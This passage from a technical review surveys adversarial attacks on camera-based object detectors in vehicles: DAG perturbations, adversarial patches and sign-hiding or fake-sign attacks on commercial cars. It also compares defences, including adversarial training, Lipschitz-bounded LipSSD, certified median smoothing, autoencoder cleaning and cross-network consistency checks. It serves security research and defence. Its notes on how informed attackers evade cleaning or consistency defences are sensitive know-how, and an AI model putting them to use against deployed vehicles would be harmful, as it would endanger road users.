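Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they call accuracy and safety "decoupled". DSGN's crashes doubled from roughly 9 to 18 in about 500 planned drives. Under the strongest perturbation, Stereo R-CNN's collision rate rose from 3.3% to 11.3%. Each test also covered a path of only about 15 metres, planned from a single moment, so the results don't show whether later frames would have corrected the errors or made them worse.

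Accuracy was even more misleading when a visible patch was placed in the part of the image towards which the vehicle was driving. For a vehicle staying in its lane, the patch lowered Stereo R-CNN's AP on easy objects only from 56.5 to 47.8, but it cut the share of scenes with a safe path from 95.3% to 54.7%. In most of the scenes that no longer had a safe path, the planner found no path at all. The collision rate rose from 1.1% to 4.7%.

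mAP is a better guide when there is no attack. Liao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.699, ignoring the sign, between a detector's mAP and its collision rate in simulation. The correlation for their own safety-oriented score is 0.925. Squaring these values shows that, in a linear fit, mAP accounts for about 49% of the variation in collision rates and their score for about 86%.

An average score can stay high even when a detector makes a single fatal miss. *EPSM* (2025) describes a constructed scene in which a detector overlooks one car approaching from the left. As the car gets closer, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04.

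For pedestrians, Cao and colleagues use a stricter measure called the practical attack success rate, which is the share of images in which at least one person has no predicted box touching them. They argue that a vehicle would still stop if a box covered only someone's upper body, although mAP counts such a box as an error.

If the software estimates distance from the height of the box, a box covering only the top half of a pedestrian doubles the estimated distance. The share of images in which an attack hides at least one pedestrian depends on how crowded the images are. If an attack hides each pedestrian with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, it succeeds in 10% of images with one pedestrian but 65% of images with ten. This measure is therefore best suited to comparing attacks on the same images.

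### The score threshold

How dangerous an attack is also depends on the confidence score below which software ignores a detection. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, trained a separate patch against each of six detectors, with full access to the model, and added it digitally to photographs of people. They counted only images in which the detector still found the person when a plain grey square of the same size replaced the patch, to exclude people it would miss just because they were partly covered.

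| Detector | Attack success at the lowest threshold | Attack success at the highest threshold |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 67.2% at 0.1 | 83.8% at 0.7 |
| YOLO26s | 40.7% at 0.1 | 67.9% at 0.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 34.7% at 0.1 | 68.6% at 0.7 |
| YOLO-World | 11.1% at 0.1 | 23.1% at 0.4 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 4.5% at 0.1 | 81.2% at 0.4 |
| GDINO-Base | 3.6% at 0.1 | 77.4% at 0.4 |

Attack success rose with the confidence threshold for every detector. But a lower threshold allows more false detections, so a manufacturer has to weigh missed pedestrians against needless braking.

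Liang and colleagues also distinguish attacks that remove the box from attacks that move it. They consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous, because the rest of the system can flag an empty output. That reasoning holds for their test images, which each contain exactly one person. On a real road, an empty output may only mean that the street is empty, so the software can't treat it as a warning.

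### Who could use DAG against a vehicle

DAG needs the detector's weights and control over the digital image, and someone at the roadside has neither. They can change an object's appearance, but they can't set every pixel the camera records. Ordinary changes in light and camera noise would also mask DAG's changes, which are typically less than half a grey level. DAG is also slow. At the 8 seconds per image that Chow and colleagues measured, a camera running at 30 frames per second would record 240 more frames before the first perturbation was ready.

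Wu and colleagues' attacks avoid the delay because they need only one gradient step per frame, or a single perturbation for the whole video. But the attacker must still intercept the images between the camera and the detector. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who has tapped into the vehicle and can alter its camera images. With that much access, an attacker could often replace the images entirely or interfere with other parts of the vehicle. The main advantage of a faint perturbation would be that someone inspecting the recordings later might not notice it.

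DAG is a more realistic threat to systems that accept image files from outside, such as software that analyses uploaded photographs or medical scans, because the attacker can supply the digital image. Saving the file may still round away part of the perturbation. The attacker needs the model's weights or a closely related model, because DAG transfers poorly between detectors with different backbones.

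DAG remains useful as a worst-case test for developers, who have the detector's weights and control the image. If DAG defeats a detector, a tiny change to the image can make that detector fail, but the test doesn't show how likely such a change is to occur on a road. A detector that withstands DAG may still fail under another attack.

### Tests on commercial cars

Physical attacks change the object instead of the image file, and researchers have tried several on commercial cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four 2023 and 2024 car models from leading brands. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 never worked. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a STOP sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6%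 in the papers that introduced the attacks.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars remember a sign once they have detected it. In the tests, a sign that was in view for one second stayed in the car's memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed the sign's position. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

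Suppose there are ten such moments, all independent. An attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it at all ten in only 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰). An attack with a 10% chance of making a false sign appear at each moment succeeds at least once in 65% of cases (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Remembering detected signs therefore protects the car against attacks that hide real signs, but makes false signs more of a problem.

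*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that production cars showed a fake speed limit or a fake "children crossing" sign on their displays as if it were real. The tests did not record whether the cars changed speed.

Commercial cars may still be vulnerable to attacks that hide signs, despite the 28 failures. Wang and colleagues drove in sunshine and at only 5 miles per hour, which gave each car many more chances to detect the sign than at normal speed. They also computed their attacks on public models, without access to the cars' software. They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure includes all the sales of five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

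### Standards and law

Two international documents cover this kind of failure in road vehicles. Both are voluntary unless a regulator or contract makes them binding, and neither sets a minimum score against a particular attack.

- ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system has no fault but its design can't cope with a situation, as when a camera misreads an unusual scene. It excludes cybersecurity threats, so a deliberate attack is outside its scope. A developer can still use adversarial tests to look for weaknesses that ordinary conditions might also expose.
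- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It asks developers to argue, with evidence, that errors in AI components don't create an unreasonable risk. Tests of robustness can form part of that evidence.

UN Regulation No. 155 covers deliberate attacks on vehicles and requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. It is binding in the European Union and other places that apply it, but it too prescribes no standard test of detectors against adversarial images.

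Article 15 of the EU AI Act is more explicit. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, road vehicles remain subject to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The European Commission must instead take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components under those laws. Article 15 applies directly to some other systems that may contain detectors, including AI-based medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

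## Which defences restore accuracy under attack

The most studied defence is adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images. Other defences limit how much a detector's scores can change, clean the image before detection, or flag suspected attacks.

### Training as a contest between attack and detector

Adversarial training is a minimum-maximum problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

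Here θ stands for the detector's weights, x for a training image, y for its true boxes and labels, and ε for the perturbation budget. The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. The two steps must alternate because a perturbation computed against earlier weights may have little effect on the current ones. Finding the exact maximum would take far too long, so in practice a few gradient steps approximate it.

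The inner step is harder for detectors because their loss has a class part and a box part, whose gradients often point in different directions. Zhang and Wang therefore made two attacked versions of each training image, one with a gradient step that raises the class loss and one with a step that raises the box loss. They trained on whichever had the higher total loss. The table gives the mAP of their SSD models on PASCAL VOC, with perturbations of at most 8 grey levels.

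| Trained on | Clean | Class-loss attack | Box-loss attack | DAG | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean images | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| class-loss attacks | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| box-loss attacks | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| attacks on the summed loss | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| the worse of the two versions | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

The last model gains 28 points under DAG but loses 24 on clean images, which is a good trade only if attacks are common. Training on box-loss attacks alone protects much less against DAG, as expected, because DAG targets labels. It still raises the score from 0.3 to 17.2, probably because it makes the shared features more stable.

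The poor result for the summed loss is surprising, because an attack on the sum can use any change within the budget. The strongest such attack should therefore find an image at least as damaging as either of the other two attacks would. Zhang and Wang attribute the result to interference between the two gradients. Their training attacks also took only one step each, which approximates the maximum loss crudely and may have contributed.

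Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, found a different imbalance, between classes. SSD averages its loss over all the default boxes that match an object. If 90 of them lie on buses and 10 on a pedestrian, the pedestrian gets a tenth of the weight, and an attack that maximises the average loss may leave the pedestrian's detection intact. Averaging the loss within each class, then across classes, raises the pedestrian's weight to a half.

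They also cap the loss of each object. Without a cap, an attack can keep raising −log p for an object that the detector already misclassifies. The gradient is zero above the cap, so the attack works on the remaining objects, much as DAG drops a target once its label is wrong. In their tests on PASCAL VOC and COCO, training on these attacks spread robustness more evenly across classes.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) attributes the loss of clean accuracy to a conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones. It introduces RobustDet, which uses a second network to estimate whether an image has been attacked and adjusts the detector's convolution filters accordingly. In the paper's own tests, RobustDet became more robust without losing clean accuracy.

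That result did not carry over to another detector. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) rebuilt RobustDet on a Faster R-CNN for street scenes. The detector's mAP under PGD rose from 0.2 to 6.2, but its mAP on clean images fell from 30.2 to 19.8. They think better training settings could improve both figures.

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, concluded that earlier defences of this kind had given a false sense of security. Adversarially training the backbone before it became part of a detector mattered most in their experiments. After a short round of adversarial fine-tuning, detectors with such a backbone were significantly more robust than those defended by earlier methods, with no change to their structure. This fits the transfer results, in which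 the backbone also mattered more than the rest of the detector.

### Retraining YOLOv3 on newer attacks

Winter and colleagues tested which attacks produce the best training images. They fine-tuned a COCO-trained YOLOv3 for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on attacked images from PASCAL VOC 2007, and another copy on the clean versions for comparison. The numbers after CAA and EBAD are strength settings in grey levels, and the OSFD images were generated using YOLOv3.

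| Fine-tuned on | Clean mAP | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

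Training on OSFD, which distorts the backbone's features, raises mAP under OSFD from 8.3 to 69.1 and lowers it by only 2.3 points on clean images. Under the strongest label attack, EBAD 50, mAP is still only 53.5. Replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raises this to 64.8 and barely lowers mAP elsewhere. Training on Phantom Sponges, which uses one perturbation for every image, works worst.

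Mixing clean images into CAA training weakened the defence against OSFD. When only a quarter of the training images carried a CAA perturbation, the detector's score under OSFD fell from 53.0 with full CAA training to 23.0, while its score on clean images rose by only about 2 points.

The table measures localisation and labelling separately to show what the training repairs. Each cell gives AP_loc, which ignores labels, followed by CSR, the share of objects found with the right label.

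| Fine-tuned on | Clean | EBAD 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean images | 80.0 / 83.8 | 62.9 / 46.2 | 5.2 / 22.3 |
| EBAD 50 | 74.5 / 79.9 | 72.8 / 73.9 | 57.5 / 66.4 |
| OSFD | 77.7 / 82.2 | 66.6 / 62.7 | 73.8 / 78.1 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 77.2 / 81.9 | 72.0 / 72.6 | 73.3 / 77.8 |

(The last row is the one that the paper labels 25% OSFD and 75% EBAD. The two mixtures seem to have changed places there, since this row fits the other mixture's mAP. The other row differs by less than two points in every cell.)

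Training on OSFD recovers about 90% of the loss in each measure under the OSFD attack. Under EBAD 50, it recovers 44% of the lost CSR but only 22% of the lost AP_loc, while training on the mixture recovers 70% and 53%. All these results use an IoU threshold of 0.5, so a recovered box may still fit loosely.

These gains are much weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because the attack images were generated against the original detectors and never recomputed against the retrained ones. Two results reflect this. The detector trained on OSFD scores 73.9 on images from a weaker CAA attack, slightly above its 73.5 on clean images, which would be very odd if the attack had been recomputed against that detector. Fine-tuning on clean images alone also raised mAP under the weakest EBAD setting from 22.0 to 48.7.

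Winter and colleagues attribute that second jump to the detector's better fit to PASCAL VOC photographs, but its clean mAP was 75.8 both before and after. A simpler explanation may be that fine-tuning changed the weights, which made perturbations tailored to the old weights less effective. In effect, the experiment measures resistance to attacks transferred from a closely related model. Zhang and Wang attacked their trained detectors directly, and their best model kept 61% of its clean score under the class-loss attack. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 keeps 94% under OSFD. The attacks and detectors differ, but the 94% would probably drop considerably under a direct attack.

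### LipSSD: limiting how far the scores can move

Adversarial training prepares a detector for particular attacks. LipSSD, which Lébé and colleagues published in July 2026, instead limits how strongly the network can respond to any small change. A network g has a Lipschitz constant of L if, for every image x and every change δ,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖,

with both sizes in the L2 norm. For layers in sequence, the constants multiply. Ten layers that each stretch a change by up to 1.5 can together stretch it by up to 58, while ten layers with a constant of 1 can't stretch it at all.

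Such a bound limits DAG because DAG works by narrowing the gap between the true class's raw score and a wrong one's. If the list of scores can move by at most Lε, the gap between any two of them can shrink by at most √2 × Lε. With L = 1 and a budget of ε = 3, that is about 4.2, so no attack within the budget could close a gap of 5.

For a convolution, the constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any input. Simply capping this value lets the smaller singular values shrink, and the gradients that training needs then fade from layer to layer. LipSSD keeps all the singular values close to 1 by repeatedly replacing the (rescaled) matrix of filter weights M with

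1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM.

A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. LipSSD also sorts values within small groups, where SSD sets negative values to zero, and most of its pooling layers take the L2 norm of a patch instead of the maximum. It keeps one of SSD's original pooling layers, whose Lipschitz constant of 3 loosens the overall bound.

LipSSD does not limit how much the last layers that compute the box corrections can magnify a change in their input. Lébé and colleagues left these layers unbounded because it is still an open question how well bounded networks can predict continuous quantities such as coordinates. The boxes still benefit from the bounded features that feed these layers. LipSSD also leaves the score threshold and NMS unchanged, so it offers no guarantee about its final detections.

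A second version, SLipSSD, multiplies the output of each convolution by a factor that depends on its numbers of inputs and outputs, which loosens the bound and improves clean accuracy. Both versions can also trade accuracy for robustness by adjusting a temperature τ in the class loss, which is the usual loss computed on τ times the scores, then divided by τ. With two classes, if the true class scores 2 higher than the other, its probability is 0.88 at τ = 1 but 0.99995 at τ = 5, so training at the higher temperature barely widens the gap further. Training at a low temperature keeps widening it, so an attack has to change the scores more to change the predicted class.

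The table shows mAP on PASCAL VOC with an L2 attack budget of 3 and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The class-loss and box-loss attacks used PGD for 40 rounds. DAG ran for 100 rounds and the three TOG attacks for 50. All the attacks had full access to the model under test.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| class loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
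| box loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| TOG, vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| TOG, fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| TOG, mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

LipSSD keeps 25.7 points under DAG without training on attacked images, but loses 22 points on clean images. Part of that drop may come from the backbone, which must be trained from scratch because ordinary pretrained weights don't satisfy the Lipschitz constraint.

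DAG is the most damaging attack on the standard SSD, but the class-loss attack does more harm to LipSSD. One possible reason is that the class loss also covers background boxes, so raising it can create false detections, while DAG attacks only boxes on objects. Testing LipSSD with DAG alone would have overestimated its robustness by nine points.

Clean accuracy barely drops on two narrower tasks, both with a budget of 1. KITTI contains street scenes with three classes, and LARD contains simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft.

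| Attack | KITTI, SSD | KITTI, SLipSSD | KITTI, LipSSD | LARD, SSD | LARD, SLipSSD | LARD, LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| DAG | 20.9 | 67.2 | 73.6 | – | – | – |
| class loss | 22.9 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 2.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 |
| box loss | 27.5 | 63.8 | 70.4 | 1.6 | 15.4 | 20.3 |
| TOG, vanishing | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 |
| TOG, fabrication | 21.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 | 4.3 | 34.8 | 45.8 |
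| TOG, mislabelling | 34.8 | 76.3 | 76.4 | – | – | – |

(LARD has no DAG or mislabelling results, presumably because "runway" is its only class. DAG could still have run with "background" as the wrong label.)

On KITTI, LipSSD loses only 3 points under DAG while SSD loses 59, but the attack is much fainter than on PASCAL VOC. The KITTI images measure 1024 by 1024 pixels, so an L2 norm of 1 typically changes each value by only 0.14 grey levels, a tenth of the typical change in the PASCAL VOC test. When Lébé and colleagues raised the limit on the norm to 3, the box-loss attack lowered LipSSD to 48.9 and SSD to 7.0. In runway detection, a safety-critical use, an equally faint change lowers LipSSD from 94.8 to about 20.

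The design also works on FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. On KITTI, the bounded version scores 72.8 under DAG, compared with 37.3 for the original, but loses 4 points on clean images. The design can't yet be applied to transformer detectors, because nobody has a settled way to bound their attention layers. Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training SSD, but the trained network runs at normal speed.

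Lébé and colleagues also combined SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's adversarial training, using an L2 budget of 1 for training and 5 for testing.

| Model | Clean | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | TOG, mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 13.6 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 38.4 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 53.7 |

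At this larger budget, the looser bound by itself gives almost no protection against DAG. When both models are adversarially trained, SLipSSD does slightly worse than SSD on the two attacks used in training and better on all the others. The adversarially trained SSD in the table has no batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a layer's values. A version with it, closer to Zhang and Wang's original, scored only 46.6 on clean images and 11.1 under DAG. Some of the large drop in accuracy they reported in 2019 may therefore come from the network's design.

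### A guarantee from two thousand noisy copies

All the scores so far depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, provide a guarantee against every perturbation below a certain size. Their method, median smoothing, works with an existing detector and needs no retraining:

1. Make 2,000 copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
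2. Remove most of the noise with a denoising network, then run the detector on every copy.
3. Group the resulting boxes by position and label, so that boxes on the same object line up.
4. For each object, report the median of each box coordinate and of the label, which the method treats as a number.

A small perturbation can shift the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the perturbation has an L2 norm below ε, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the old results, Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With their values, ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, these are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Suppose the left edge of a car falls at pixel 96 at the lower percentile and at pixel 110 at the upper one. No perturbation within the budget can then move the reported edge outside that range. (A mean would give a much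 weaker guarantee, since a few wild boxes can drag it a long way.)

A box counts as certified if its label is the same at both percentiles and even the worst combination of permitted edges has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true object. Each bound is estimated from random samples and holds with 99.999% confidence.

On COCO, smoothing lowers YOLOv3's clean AP from 48.7 to about 32, and the guaranteed AP is only 4.2 for YOLOv3 and 1.5 for Faster R-CNN. Smoothing is also slow, since 2,000 passes one after another would take Faster R-CNN nearly five minutes at the 0.14 seconds per image that Chow and colleagues measured.

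The guarantee also covers only tiny perturbations. Its L2 limit of 0.36 becomes 92 on the 0 to 255 scale, about a fifth of the norm of changing a single pixel from black to white. A DAG perturbation with a typical change of a quarter of a grey level across a 1000 by 600 photograph has a norm of about 335, so it falls outside the guarantee.

Chiang and colleagues also ran DAG against the smoothed detector within the guaranteed budget, and recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the detector is much more robust than guaranteed. They may be right, but their attack estimated each gradient from only five noisy copies and took 20 steps. An attack with more copies and steps might reduce recall further, since the guarantee allows a larger drop.

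Certification has advanced slowly since then. Lébé and colleagues mention one method for images with a single object and another for runway detection in 128-by-128-pixel crops.

### Cleaning the image first

A cleaning defence is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the detector. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025), Song, Kim and colleagues used a small autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it on clean photographs, hoping it would reproduce the scene without the perturbation. They tested it with the YOLOv5 detector on 999 COCO images of vehicles.

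| Images | mAP, averaged over thresholds | mAP at IoU 0.5 | mAP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| attacked | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| attacked, then cleaned | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

Cleaning recovers about a seventh of the lost accuracy at the loose threshold and slightly lowers accuracy further at the strict one. Song and colleagues attribute this to lost detail, because the autoencoder halves the image's width and height, which blurs the edges that a detector needs to place a box exactly. They didn't report results for unattacked images passed through the autoencoder, which would have shown how much the blurring alone reduces accuracy.

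The attack in this test was Perlin noise, a swirling pattern used in computer graphics for natural textures, and was not computed from YOLOv5's gradients. DAG's changes are much fainter and would probably be easier to remove, since even halving the image's width and height undoes most of them. But an attacker who knows about the autoencoder can treat it as the detector's first layer and compute the perturbation using gradients through both, which Song and colleagues acknowledge they did not test. Random cleaning steps make this harder, but a standard way around them is to average the gradient over many random draws, as Chiang and colleagues did in their own DAG test.

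Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, give examples of cleaning defences that fail against an informed attacker. One defence smooths areas with sharp changes in brightness, so it misses patches with a smooth texture. Another looks for square patches and misses irregular ones. AdROD instead generates new variants of the detector for every frame and combines their results, so the attacker can't know the exact weights in use. Running ten variants cuts the speed on a vehicle computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second. A mode that needs less computation starts them only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, which might not help with an object that the detector never found. AdROD deals with physical patches and assumes that the attacker can't alter the digital image, so its results don't apply directly to DAG.

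### Checking one network against another

A driving system often runs several networks on the same image. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit use this to spot attacks, by comparing an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object. In their paper of August 2026, two outputs match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score is

2 × matches / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation network).

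If the detector reports 10 objects, the other network 8, and 7 of them match, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 30 objects, of which only 3 match, the score falls to 6/38, or 0.16. The system flags any image whose score is below a threshold.

The test covered 30 pairs of networks on 1,000 street scenes, using PGD attacks with a budget of 16 grey levels. The AUC, which is the probability that a random attacked image has a lower consistency score than a random clean one, was above 85% for every pair and reached 99.9% for the best. The best pairs had similar backbones, even though attacks transfer easily between such networks. Both networks then fail, but they detect different false objects and miss different real ones. Such pairs also agree more closely on clean images, which makes a disagreement easier to detect.

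An informed attacker would try to make both networks fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues built such an attack by adding a term that rewards similar outputs.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| on the detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| on both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

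Even with the greatest weight on agreement, AUC was 0.95, but that attack tried to ruin the whole scene. Someone who wants to hide one pedestrian could erase only that person from both networks' outputs. If the networks agreed on all ten objects before the attack and on the remaining nine after it, their agreement score would be 1 both times. Chen and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

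An alarm also doesn't restore lost detections. The vehicle still has to slow down, rely on another sensor or hand over control, even when the alarm is false. If 1% of clean frames fell below the threshold, a camera at 30 frames per second would trigger 18 false alarms a minute, so a practical system would probably have to wait for several suspicious frames in a row.
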